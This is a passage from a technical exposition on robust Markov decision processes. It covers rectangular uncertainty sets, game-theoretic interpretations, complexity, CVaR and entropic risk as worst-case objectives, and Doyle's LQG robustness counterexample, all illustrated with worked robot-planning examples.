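where p ranges over 𝒰(s, a). This is the ordinary equation with a minimum in front of the sum. If two tables of values differ by at most d, the right-hand sides differ by at most γd, because neither the minimum nor the maximum can widen the gap. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it.

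This solution is the best return the agent can guarantee. If the agent always takes the maximising action, the next reward plus γV(s′) averages at least V(s), whatever probabilities nature uses. Applying this bound at each step shows that the discounted rewards over n steps plus γⁿV(sₙ) average at least V(s₀). The last term vanishes as n grows, so the expected return is at least V(s₀).

Now suppose that, for each state and action, nature uses the minimising p every time. No action can then bring the average above V(s), so no policy, with or without memory, can achieve more than V(s₀).

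The first half of this argument holds even if nature changes the probabilities at every step based on the whole run so far, and the second half needs only a nature that keeps them fixed.

Here is one pass of the calculation for a robot that is upright and can take a long or a short stride. It ends up fallen, stumbling or upright, and the current estimates of V for these states are 0, 4 and 10. A long stride earns 2, a short one earns 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The engineer knows each probability only to within an interval:

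| Stride | Fallen (V = 0) | Stumbling (V = 4) | Upright (V = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.60–0.80 |
| Short | 0.01–0.03 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.82–0.94 |

For the long stride, nature can't put both bad outcomes at their upper limits, because 0.15 and 0.30 plus the 0.60 minimum for "upright" add up to more than 1. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple procedure for finding the worst allowed combination. Every probability starts at its lower limit, and what remains goes to the worst state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. For the long stride, the lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25. "Fallen" takes 0.10 and reaches its limit, "stumbling" takes the other 0.15, and "upright" stays at 0.60. The average of V is then 0.25 × 4 +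 0.60 × 10 = 7, so the long stride is worth 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.30.

The same procedure gives the short stride probabilities of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.82, and a value of 8.42. The robust planner takes the short stride and sets V(upright) to 8.42 for the next pass. A planner that used the midpoints of the intervals would value the strides at 9.02 and 8.78 and take the long one. (The worst probabilities depend on the current ranking of the states, so they can change from one pass to the next.)

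### Rectangular sets and the games they create

The second half of the proof requires that nature's minimising choices, one for each state and action, fit together into a single kernel that belongs to 𝒰. They always do if 𝒰 contains every combination of the lists in the sets 𝒰(s, a), a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. Under the weaker property of s-rectangularity, nature still chooses separately for each state, but each choice sets the probabilities for all actions in that state.

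In one of Suilen and colleagues' examples, one action in a state has an uncertain transition probability x between 0.1 and 0.4, and the corresponding probability for the other action is 2x. This uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. If a probability in a second state must also equal x, the set is neither. The set for a yard with one unknown coefficient of friction is usually neither, because the same coefficient affects every stride.

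With s-rectangularity, it matters whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues show this with a state in which two actions lead to destinations effectively worth 50 and 100. The first action reaches the worse destination with probability x, and the second reaches the better one with the same probability, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it chooses x = 0.9 for the first and x = 0.1 for the second, so the agent expects 55 either way. If nature must choose x without seeing the action, its best choice is ½, and the agent expects 75.

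These two timings correspond to two kinds of stochastic game. An (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP is a turn-based game. In state s, the agent picks an action a, which moves the game to position (s, a), where nature picks the probabilities of the next state. One step of the original problem takes two moves, so Grand-Clément gives each move a discount factor of √γ. Since nature always moves second, the agent gains nothing by randomizing, and some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state.

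An s-rectangular robust MDP with a convex set (one that contains all mixtures of its members) is a game in which both players move at the same time. The agent may now have to randomise, so its Bellman equation maximises over probabilities x(a) instead of single actions:

V(s) = maxₓ min_P Σₐ x(a) Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a room with two locked doors. At each step the agent tries one door. The first opens with probability p and gives a reward of 1, and the second opens with probability 1 − p and gives a reward of 2. If the door stays shut, the agent tries again. Nature picks p between 0 and 1. An agent that always tries the same door can't guarantee any reward, because nature can keep that door shut. At γ = ½, the best policy tries the first door with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, and guarantees 0.85. This probability is irrational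 even though the inputs are all simple fractions, which is a small practical nuisance because no computer can write out the optimal policy exactly in decimals.

Stochastic games predate robust MDPs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953, with both players moving at once. By Grand-Clément's account, Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973. They used what are now called (s,a)-rectangular sets and noticed the resemblance to Shapley's games, although their model is closer to a turn-based game. In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the modern (s,a)-rectangular theory, with fast methods for computing the inner minimum. The name "s-rectangular" comes from a 2013 paper by Wiesemann and colleagues.

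### Once for all, or again at every step

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) both distinguish two meanings of "the worst kernel in the set". In Iyengar's terms, static nature must use the same probabilities each time a state and action recur, while dynamic nature may choose new ones. Nilim and El Ghaoui call the same two models time-stationary and time-varying. An unknown floor is an example of static nature, while a person who pushes the robot is closer to dynamic nature.

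Iyengar showed that for (s,a)-rectangular sets, the two models have the same robust value when both sides use stationary policies (policies that depend only on the current state). The proof above explains why and extends the result beyond stationary policies. The agent can guarantee V(s₀) even against a nature that moves at every step, and a nature that never moves can already hold the agent to V(s₀), even if the agent uses memory. A program that solves the robust Bellman equation therefore gives the same answer for both models, so it doesn't need the model specified as an input, and its output can't be used to identify the model.

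This is consistent with the two-button game, where learning raised the agent's guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29 when the wiring was fixed, because the set there was not convex. It contained only two kernels, one in which the left button works and one in which the right button does. If the engineer adds all the mixtures, static nature can pick the kernel in which each button works half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and its guarantee drops to 2.37. In the (s,a)-rectangular version, nature can pick the kernel in which both buttons lead to the bad state, and again the first press reveals nothing useful. In both versions, enlarging the set removes the value of learning, even though the kernel is still fixed.

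Grand-Clément separates three kinds of nature that move at every step, according to what they have seen when they choose. Next to a nature that chooses once, they compare as follows:

| When nature chooses | What the answer depends on | Policy that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, after seeing the state and action | Possible probabilities for each state and action separately | One fixed action per state |
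| Each step, after seeing the state only | Possible probabilities for each state separately | May need to randomise |
| Each step, before seeing the state | The whole set, with its links between states | May also need the time step |
| Once, before the run | The whole set, with its links between states | May need full memory |

In the first two rows, any links between states in the engineer's set have no effect. Suppose each kernel in the set has a single coefficient of friction for the whole yard. If nature chooses a kernel again at every step after seeing where the robot is, it can still make the floor slippery by the gate and sticky by the steps. Grand-Clément shows that letting nature choose this way is equivalent to replacing the set with its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

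His Example 4.6 shows how much the answers can differ when the set is not rectangular. A process has two states, s₀ and s₁, and the agent makes no decisions. The process starts in s₀ and earns 1 at every step in which it stays in the same state. From either state, kernel P¹ sends it to s₀ and kernel P² sends it to s₁. The uncertainty set contains these two kernels and all their mixtures.

Suppose nature must choose a mixture once, with weight λ on P¹. The next state is then s₀ with probability λ, wherever the process is now. The first step earns λ on average. After that the process is in s₀ with probability λ and in s₁ with probability 1 − λ, so it stays put with probability λ² + (1 − λ)². At γ = ½ the later steps have a total weight of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and the return is

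λ + λ² + (1 − λ)² = 2λ² − λ + 1.

This is lowest at λ = ¼, where it equals 7/8. If nature can switch models between steps, it can use P² at the first step, P¹ at the second, P² at the third and so on. The process then changes state at every step and earns 0. At γ = 0.9, the lowest value is 4.99 when the model is fixed and 0 when nature can switch.

To reach 0, nature has to coordinate its switches with where the process is, but it can do this with only the starting state and a clock, without observing the process as it runs. Switching alone isn't enough. If a coin with a fixed bias chose between P¹ and P² at each step, the process would behave as it does under the mean kernel, which is one of the mixtures, so it would earn at least 7/8.

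A planner that applies the robust Bellman equation to this set also gets 0. The equation lets nature use P² in s₀ and P¹ in s₁, a combination that no single kernel in the set allows. The resulting value is exact for a switching opponent, but it is too low by at least 7/8 when λ is unknown and fixed.

The equivalence between a fixed nature and a changing one also depends on the agent seeing the state. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is a robust POMDP. Suppose nature puts a ball under one of two cups before each guess, and the agent sees where it was only after guessing. The uncertain probabilities belong to a single state, so the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. The agent is wrong at most once if nature has to use the same cup every time, but it can guarantee getting only half its guesses right if nature may change cups. If the agent could see the ball before guessing,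 it would always be right in both versions.

A robust POMDP therefore has to specify more than an uncertainty set. It also has to specify whether nature repeats its choice when a hidden state recurs, whether nature sees that state, and what nature knows about the agent's observations. For the case where one complete kernel from a finite list holds throughout the run, Suilen and colleagues describe a conversion to an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the kernel. This doesn't make the problem easy, because robust POMDPs include all ordinary POMDPs, and no algorithm can compute optimal policies for every ordinary POMDP with an infinite horizon.

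### What an opponent adds to a bad parameter

An opponent, unlike a coefficient of friction, may observe the state, the action or only the time. The two-button game and Example 4.6 show that each of these observations can help her a lot. The uncertainty set does not specify what she observes, so the same set gives different answers in different rows of the table above.

An opponent can also randomise, but secretly drawing a kernel at random at every step gives her no advantage if the set of kernels is convex, because the set already contains the mean kernel.

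Then there is her response to the agent's policy. The minimum in the robust objective comes after the maximum, so each policy meets its own worst kernel. Real concrete has one coefficient of friction whichever stride the engineer chooses, but a person who has watched the robot practise may well choose her pushes to suit its stride. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, and for convex s-rectangular ones, the order turns out not to matter:

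max over π of min over P = min over P of max over π.

Grand-Clément points out that this is the same as having a policy and a kernel that are best responses to each other. In these cases the agent loses nothing by announcing its policy in advance. But when the set contains only the two fixed wirings, an agent that knows the wiring before it starts earns 4.74, while one that doesn't know it can guarantee only 4.29.

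Players in a stochastic game also observe each other's past moves, whereas the agent in a robust MDP sees states and its own actions but never the probabilities that nature used. This makes no difference for discounted returns and convex rectangular sets, because both sides need only the current state. It can make a difference when the objective is long-run average reward. Grand-Clément warns that players in simultaneous games with that objective may need the whole history, including each other's moves, so the theorems don't automatically apply to robust MDPs.

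An opponent's aims need not be the exact reverse of the agent's. Suppose the agent and another person meet in a corridor and each steps to one side. If the other person wants a collision, the best the agent can do is choose a side by coin toss and get past half the time. If she also wants to get past, both can keep to the right and succeed every time. With a worst-case policy, the expected return still can't fall below the guarantee whatever she does within the uncertainty set, but the agent gives up the benefit of cooperating. Similarly, if the transitions in the stride example were chosen to help the robot, the planner would assign the spare probability to the best state first, and the long stride would be worth 9.74 instead of 8.30. The guarantee doesn't apply if the other person does something outside the set, such as stretching a rope across the corridor.

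### How hard the worst case is to find

Wiesemann and colleagues worked out in 2013 how the difficulty depends on the shape of the set when nature chooses once. Suilen and colleagues' survey gives their results for convex sets and discounted returns:

| Convex uncertainty set | Policy that suffices | Finding one policy's worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time |
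| s-rectangular | Randomised, without memory | Polynomial time |
| Neither | Randomised, with memory | NP-hard |

For non-convex sets, the survey lists all three cases as NP-hard in general.

The bottom row can be hard even when the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors about a traveller who moves between towns along one-way roads and earns 1 whenever she is at home. Nature picks the probabilities of taking each road, subject to the condition that the probabilities of arriving in each town also add up to 1. Nature therefore can't choose each town's probabilities independently, and with n towns, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. This means her return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reduce it to exactly that amount only by sending her through every other town once before she gets home. Deciding whether the roads allow such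 a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. With five towns and γ = 0.9, for example, nature can get her return down to 2.44 only if such a tour exists.

The "polynomial time" entries need a qualification. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, explains that earlier polynomial-time results for finding robust policies are for approximate answers, with the precision and discount factor held constant. As in ordinary MDPs, the number of passes grows as γ approaches 1, and γ can be very close to 1 even when it takes few digits to write. If 1 − γ is 2⁻²⁰, which takes 20 binary digits, cutting the error a hundredfold takes up to 4.8 million passes.

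Pérez therefore asks for an exact answer to whether some policy can guarantee at least a given return when linear inequalities describe the set. For (s,a)-rectangular sets this question is in NP, because a policy that guarantees the return proves that the answer is yes, and a computer can check it by evaluating the policy exactly in polynomial time. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also finishes in polynomial time if γ is held constant. For s-rectangular sets, where the optimal probabilities can be irrational, Pérez shows only that the question is in PSPACE, meaning that polynomial memory is enough but the running time may be exponential.

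An exact polynomial-time method for the yes-or-no question, with γ as part of the input, would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph forever, and the winner depends on whether the highest number the token keeps revisiting is odd or even. Whether the winner can be found in polynomial time was still a long-standing open question when Pérez wrote in April 2026, so the reduction doesn't prove that robust MDPs are intractable.

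Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 add some hardness results, with proofs that he found using ChatGPT. For example, if the rewards are uncertain as well as the transitions, finding a policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard even for a convex s-rectangular set. This problem is harder than Pérez's, so the result does not settle the parity-game question.

### The charge of excessive caution

The most common complaint about robust MDPs is that they are too pessimistic. This is partly due to the size of the uncertainty set, which depends on how the engineer builds it from data. But a rectangular set can be too pessimistic even when every interval in it is correct.

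Suppose the robot has to cross a metal ramp, which is slippery in the cold, and then a tar path, which is sticky in the heat. Let c run from 0 on the hottest day to 1 on the coldest. The robot fails on the ramp with probability 0.2c and on the tar with probability 0.2(1 − c). It gets across both with probability

(1 − 0.2c)(0.8 + 0.2c),

which is never below 0.80. A rectangular set lets nature make the ramp cold and the tar hot on the same day, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If there is a detour that succeeds 75% of the time in any weather, the rectangular planner takes it, although the direct route is better at every temperature.

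This is a mistake when the planner treats a fixed unknown as if it could change. But if somebody can heat the tar after the robot has crossed the cold ramp, 0.64 is the correct worst case and the detour is the correct choice.

A cleverer Bellman equation for the same states can't fix this. Grand-Clément proves that if the robust Bellman equation is correct for all rewards, starting states and discount factors, then the set must be s-rectangular once all mixtures have been added. An engineer who wants to keep the link between the ramp and the tar must accept a harder problem, restrict the rewards, or enlarge the state.

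Several researchers have tried coupled uncertainty sets, which keep some of the links. In the factor (or r-rectangular) model, each patch of ground is a known blend of a few surfaces, say 30% gravel and 70% concrete, and only the behaviour of each surface is uncertain. The worst case then can't have gravel that is slippery in one place and safe in another. Grand-Clément shows that solving this model is NP-hard in general but tractable if the reward at each step doesn't depend on the next state.

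The factor model is tractable, but it doesn't reduce the pessimism. The inner problem is to minimise the average of V over next states, which is a weighted sum with one term per surface. The gravel behaviour that minimises gravel's term is the same for every patch, so nature would choose it everywhere even if it could choose separately for each patch. The optimal value is therefore the same as for the (s,a)-rectangular extension. Linking places makes the worst case less severe only when nature's best choices for those places conflict, as they do in the two places linked by the temperature.

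In another coupled set, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", the system can depart from its nominal probabilities only a limited number of times. Suppose the robot takes ten steps, each with a 1% chance of a fall, and nature can raise this to 10%. If nature can do so at every step, the robot completes the walk with probability 0.35. If nature can do so only twice, the probability is 0.75, compared with 0.90 when nature does nothing. The Bellman equation works again once the state includes the number of departures remaining. The engineer has to justify the limit of two, which is easier for rare equipment faults than for a person who can push the robot as often as she likes.

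A different reply keeps the set and changes the objective. The regret of a policy under a kernel P is the gap between the best return that any policy could earn under P and what this policy earns. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of max over P of [V*(P) − E[return | π, P]],

where V*(P) is the best possible expected return under P.

Suppose a fast policy earns 100 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, while a slow one earns 10 on a dry floor and 1 on ice. A worst-case planner chooses the slow policy, giving up 90 on a dry floor to gain 1 on ice. Minimax regret favors the fast policy, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 90 for the slow one. This seems sensible if the only harm from a fall is the lost reward. If a return of 0 means a broken robot, the rewards need correcting to include that damage, because neither rule can account for it otherwise.

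Under minimax regret, adding a policy that the planner doesn't choose can reverse its choice between the other two. Suppose a third policy, crampons, earns 95 on ice and 0 on a dry floor. On ice, the fast policy's regret is now 95 and the slow policy's is 94, while crampons have a regret of 100 on a dry floor. If the planner has to choose one of the three without randomizing, it now chooses the slow policy instead of the fast one. The planner also can no longer use the simple Bellman equation, even for a rectangular set, because V*(P) depends on the probabilities in every state at once.

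Regret makes most sense for a kernel that is fixed but unknown. In the two-button game with fixed wiring, an agent that tosses a coin for its first press and then learns has a regret of 0.45 under either wiring, and one that tosses a coin every round has a regret of 2.37. When an opponent rewires the buttons, regret no longer has a clear baseline. One can always list the presses that would have earned 4.74 in a past run, but the opponent would have wired the buttons differently if the agent had been following that list.

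## Theorems that link the objectives, and how they are misread

Some risk-averse objectives under a known kernel are exactly equal to a worst case over many kernels. These equalities are useful for computation, but people can misread them as proof that a policy designed for one kind of uncertainty is also robust to another. Whether it is depends on which worst case appears in the theorem.

### CVaR as a worst case

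Take a finite list of outcomes, where outcome i has probability pᵢ and return zᵢ. An opponent may multiply each probability by a weight ξᵢ of at most 1/α, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. She wants the average return to be as low as possible:

min Σ ξᵢpᵢzᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1/α and Σ ξᵢpᵢ = 1.

Her best plan is to give the full weight 1/α to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on. This multiplies each outcome's probability by 1/α, so the new probabilities sum to 1 once she has covered the worst fraction α of the original distribution. The last outcome she reaches may need a smaller weight, and all better outcomes get zero. The expected value under these weights is the average over the worst fraction α, which is CVaR.

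In the yard crossing at α = 0.1, for example, the opponent can raise the chance of a fall from 5% to 50%, which gives the CVaR of −45.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, applied this to whole runs. The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities. If an opponent multiplies the transition probability at step t by δₜ, the probability of the run changes by the product of these factors. Their result is that CVaR at level α equals the lowest expected return that she can force when

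δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

along every possible run. They interpret the limit 1/α as a budget for modelling errors, and conclude that a planner who maximises CVaR is also robust to such errors.

Suppose a robot takes ten strides, each with a 20% chance of a slip that costs 1. It loses 2 on average, and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is −3.8. An opponent who could multiply the chance of a slip by five at every stride would make the robot slip all ten times and lose 10. Chow and colleagues have this kind of comparison in mind when they describe their budget as much less conservative than a separate worst case at each step.

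That isn't always so, however. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 1% chance of a fall, which ends the run. If the opponent can multiply this chance by five at every step, the robot gets through with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. Under the CVaR budget with α = 0.2, that probability is only 0.52. Raising the chance of a fall makes a safe step slightly less likely, so each safe step has a factor below 1 and leaves the opponent more than a factor of five for later steps. By the tenth step, the opponent can raise the chance of a fall to 8%.

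### Which modelling errors the theorem covers

Chow and colleagues write each factor in this theorem as a function of the time, the current state and the next state, but the equality holds in general only if the factors can depend on the whole history. The opponent that chooses them is therefore different from a fixed error in the model, such as a wrong coefficient of friction.

Three tosses of a fair coin show that the opponent may need to remember more than the current state. Let the state be the latest toss, and let each tail cost 1. At α = ½, the opponent must make the four sequences with at least two tails equally likely and rule out the rest. If the second toss was a tail, the third must be fair when the first was also a tail, and certain to be a tail when the first was a head. The current state is the same in both cases, so the opponent has to remember the first toss. This makes it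 more like an adversary that reacts to events than a fixed but unknown transition model.

The adversary can still imitate a fixed error if her budget is big enough, but the budget covers the whole run and a persistent error uses it up quickly. If the true chance of a slip is 30% rather than 20%, ten slips in a row are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as in the model, so the theorem covers this error only if α is below 1/58. It then guarantees an average loss of at most 5.4, although the true average is 3. Over 100 strides, the ratio is about 4 × 10¹⁷. A policy chosen with a larger α may still perform well at the higher slip rate, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

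Some errors lie outside the budget at every α. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that multiplying probabilities affects only events that already have a nonzero probability. If the simulator has no oil by the gate and the robot never falls there, no weight will make it fall. In the extreme case of a deterministic simulator, each policy has only one possible return, so CVaR equals that return at all levels and the most cautious planner behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one. By contrast, an uncertainty set that limits the absolute change in each probability can raise a probability from zero to 0.05.

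Chow and colleagues tested how well their planner works when its model is wrong. A vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went to a random neighbouring cell. They planned on one map and tested on 20 others, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of being shifted by one cell. In 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy (α = 0.11) failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only about 4% higher.

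The theorem doesn't explain this large improvement, because a shifted obstacle makes the vehicle crash in a cell where the planning map gave a crash zero probability. The improvement probably arose because the cautious planner kept its distance from obstacles, where random moves are dangerous, and that distance also helped when an obstacle was one cell out of place. It would not help against an unmapped obstacle in the middle of the route.

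### An error in the usual algorithm

To compute CVaR step by step, Chow and colleagues added the current risk level α to the state. If the opponent gives the next state a weight of ξ, the rest of the run is judged at level αξ. This decomposition is correct for a fixed policy. They then used it to find the best policy by letting the agent choose the best action at each risk level, and claimed that the result approaches the true optimum as the grid of risk levels becomes finer.

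Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this is false for any grid. The agent is supposed to choose a policy first, and the opponent then chooses the weights that are worst for that policy. The algorithm reverses the order, so the agent picks its action knowing how the opponent has divided the weights between the states. This can only help the agent, so the computed value can be too high.

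Their counterexample has a single time step and α = 0.5. Here is another of the same kind, in which a robot starts in a corridor or a yard with equal probability. In the corridor, it always earns 11. In the yard, it can take a slow route that always earns 6 or a fast route that earns 0 or 16 with equal probability.

At α = 0.5, the worst half of outcomes for the slow route is all the yard runs, so its CVaR is 6. For the fast route, the worst half consists of the yard runs that earn 0 and an equal share of corridor runs, so its CVaR is 5.5. The slow route is better. (Choosing at random between the two doesn't beat 6 either.)

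Now let the opponent put a total probability ζ on the yard. The slow route then contributes 6ζ to the average. The fast route contributes nothing up to ζ = ½, because she can spend everything on the bad outcome, and 16(ζ − ½) beyond that. The algorithm computes

min over ζ of [max(6ζ, 16ζ − 8) + 11(1 − ζ)],

using the part of the fast route's formula that matters here. The minimum is 7.0, at ζ = 0.8. Neither route is worth that much. Against the slow route the opponent would really choose ζ = 1, and against the fast one ζ = ½, but the algorithm makes her settle on one ζ before she knows the route. At ζ = 0.8 both routes contribute 4.8, so the algorithm can't even tell which is better.

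Hau and colleagues suggest that people missed the problem because the decomposition does work for evaluating a fixed policy. They list several later papers that relied on the decomposition, including Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes's paper on a Bayes-adaptive planner. The returns measured in that paper's betting and navigation tests are still valid because they came from simulated episodes, but the planner is no longer guaranteed to approach the best possible CVaR. Methods that add the running total of rewards to the state are unaffected.

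Godbout and Durand looked for the cause in how the algorithm evaluates its own policy. That policy chooses its action using the current risk level, which depends on the weights the opponent is assumed to have chosen. Changing those weights therefore changes the policy in the calculation, whereas the robot in the yard keeps to its route. They prove that the computed value is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They call the difference the evaluation gap. In the example, the gap is 1 if the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the slow route and 1.5 if it picks the fast one.

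They also give an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, whatever algorithm one uses to look for it. One of the attractions of the original method was that it promised policies for all levels at once. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level that matters. (Their analysis is restricted to policies that don't randomise.)

### Entropic risk and the price of changing the model

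CVaR puts a hard cap on how much the opponent can change each probability. With the entropic risk measure she can change probabilities as much as she likes, but she pays for it. The price is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between her distribution Q and the model P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

This is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. For a cautious agent (β < 0) and a return Z,

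ERM_β(Z) = min over Q of [E_Q[Z] + KL(Q‖P)/|β|].

To see why, let Q* be the distribution with probabilities proportional to pᵢ exp(βzᵢ), which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. Substituting the definitions shows that the expression in brackets equals ERM_β(Z) + KL(Q‖Q*)/|β|. The last term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*.

In the yard crossing at β = −0.01, the opponent raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 13.7%, which lowers the average return to −5.0. Adding the opponent's penalty of 5.5 for changing the model gives the entropic value of 0.45. At β = −0.1, the penalty for the same change is a tenth as large, so the opponent makes a fall almost certain.

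In a 2012 paper, Takayuki Osogami showed that, for MDPs, minimising an expected exponential cost is equivalent to minimising a worst-case expected cost with a relative-entropy penalty on the transition probabilities. The total penalty is the expected sum of the penalties the opponent incurs at each step.

Rearranging the formula gives a guarantee for any alternative model Q:

E_Q[Z] ≥ ERM_β(Z) − KL(Q‖P)/|β|.

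The guarantee weakens gradually as the model gets worse, so it suits a persistent error better than CVaR's cap does. In the ten-stride example, if the true slip rate is 30% instead of 20%, the relative entropy is 0.028 per stride, or 0.28 in total. At β = −0.5 the entropic value is −2.44, so the average loss is at most 2.44 + 0.28/0.5 = 3.00, almost exactly the true average. Choosing such a good β requires knowing roughly how wrong the model is.

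The guarantee is still useless for transitions that the model rules out, because the relative entropy is infinite if Q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under P. Hau and colleagues describe a hard-limit version, entropic value at risk, which also leaves out these transitions because it takes the worst average over only those Q with relative entropy of at most −ln α.

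Control engineers found a similar link much earlier. In 1973 David Jacobson studied linear systems with Gaussian noise and an exponential of a quadratic cost, and showed that the optimal controller also solves a deterministic game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances. Shifting the mean of Gaussian noise with variance s² by d gives it a relative entropy of d²/(2s²) from the original noise, so the opponent is in effect penalized for the energy of the disturbance. In 1988 Keith Glover and John Doyle connected this result to H-infinity control, which limits how much a system can amplify disturbances of any shape. Such a limit guarantees stability when errors in the dynamics are small enough in a precise sense.

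A controller that minimises an exponential cost can therefore be protected against some modelling errors. As β approaches zero, the opponent's penalty for changing the model grows without bound and the objective becomes the ordinary average. In that limit, there is no guarantee for any model other than the nominal one.

### Doyle's counterexample

A controller designed for a noisy world may not tolerate even a small error in its model. Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* is the standard argument for this. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimizes average cost for a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and the controller multiplies that estimate by a fixed gain.

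When the controller has access to the full state and needs no filter, the optimal design has generous safety margins. With a single input, the loop remains stable as long as the control's effect is more than half its assumed size, with no upper limit. Doyle showed that no such margin is guaranteed once a filter has to estimate the state.

His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and one control, u:

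dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller observes only y. The noise w has intensity σ, the measurement noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The number m is the strength of the control, which the designer believes is 1.

Under that belief, the optimal controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both of them by d times its prediction error y − x̂₁. The two gains are

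f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

so if q = σ = 60, both are 10.

The real system and the filter together have four variables. Their deviations grow or shrink at rates λ that solve

λ⁴ + 16λ³ + 66λ² + (200m − 184)λ + (101 − 100m) = 0.

The loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires all the coefficients to be positive. The last coefficient reaches zero at m = 1.01, so the loop is unstable if the control is more than 1% stronger than the designer believed. At m = 1.02, a small deviation doubles about every 16 time units. The loop stays stable if the control is up to about 7% weaker than believed.

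With general gains, the last coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)fd, so the control can be stronger than expected by at most a fraction 1/(fd). Both gains are at least 4, so this margin never exceeds 6.25% for any choice of q and σ, and it shrinks towards zero as either gain grows. A designer who assumes more noise, perhaps to be safe, gets a larger d and a more fragile controller.

The filter causes this. If the controller measured x₁ and x₂ directly, the same gain of 10 would give λ² + (10m − 2)λ + 1 = 0, and the system would be stable for every m above 0.2. But the filter predicts the effect of the control as if m were 1. When the prediction is wrong, the filter treats the error as noise and adjusts its estimates accordingly, and the controller acts on those estimates.

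The optimality theorem is correct. No controller has a lower average cost at m = 1, so testing this one at m = 1 would only confirm how good it is. Doyle's system is a difficult case because it is unstable without control, and many LQG controllers have comfortable margins. But Doyle showed that optimality doesn't guarantee such margins, so an engineer has to check them for each controller.

Assuming noise in the design can make the controller more robust if the noise enters at the control input. Suppose the designer keeps σ = 60 but assumes that w affects only x₂, the variable the control acts on. The filter's two gains become 6.2 and 13.0, and the controller now tolerates a 12.6% rise in m. An error in m acts like a disturbance at the same point, so designing the filter for noise there also helps with the error. In 1979 Doyle and Gunter Stein turned this idea into a design method that adds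 fictitious noise at the control input. The noise stands in for modelling error, and how well it works depends on how closely it resembles that error.

### Why the worst case is so convenient

Entropic risk has another attraction, which is that it almost satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation. In his lecture slides, Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, lists the properties that make one possible for random returns under a known kernel. Most importantly, the risk of the whole has to equal the risk of the later risks, as it does for averages. CVaR fails this test and entropic risk passes it. Discounting causes a complication, which one can fix by using the risk level βγᵗ at step t:

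Vₜ(s) = maxₐ ERM_{βγᵗ}[r + γVₜ₊₁(s′)].

The agent becomes less cautious as the run goes on, because later rewards matter less.

When the kernel is unknown, however, applying entropic risk to the expected returns under each possible kernel does not always give a Bellman equation on the original states. Of the measures that Benyamine and colleagues considered, only the worst case, the best case and (for resampled kernels) the average give one for every MDP in which the uncertainties in different states are independent and the possible kernels form a convex set.

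Most of their proof comes from one small process without decisions. From the start it goes left with an unknown probability Z and right otherwise. Write X and Y for the expected returns from there, which are also unknown, and let X, Y and Z be independent. If ρ is the measure, a Bellman equation requires

ρ(γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y]) = ρ(γ[Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)]).

The left side is the true value. The right side is the result of first replacing each continuation with a single number, as a planner does when it stores one value per state.

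The first step is to show that ρ leaves constants unchanged. Setting Z = 1 in the equation then gives ρ(γX) = γρ(X), so rescaling the returns must rescale the measure by the same factor. This rules out entropic risk, whose caution depends on the units of the returns. Setting Z = ½ gives ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for independent X and Y, which rules out CVaR. For example, if X and Y are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over the worst half of outcomes, which is a CVaR, is ¼ for each but ⅔ for their sum, rather than the ½ that additivity requires.

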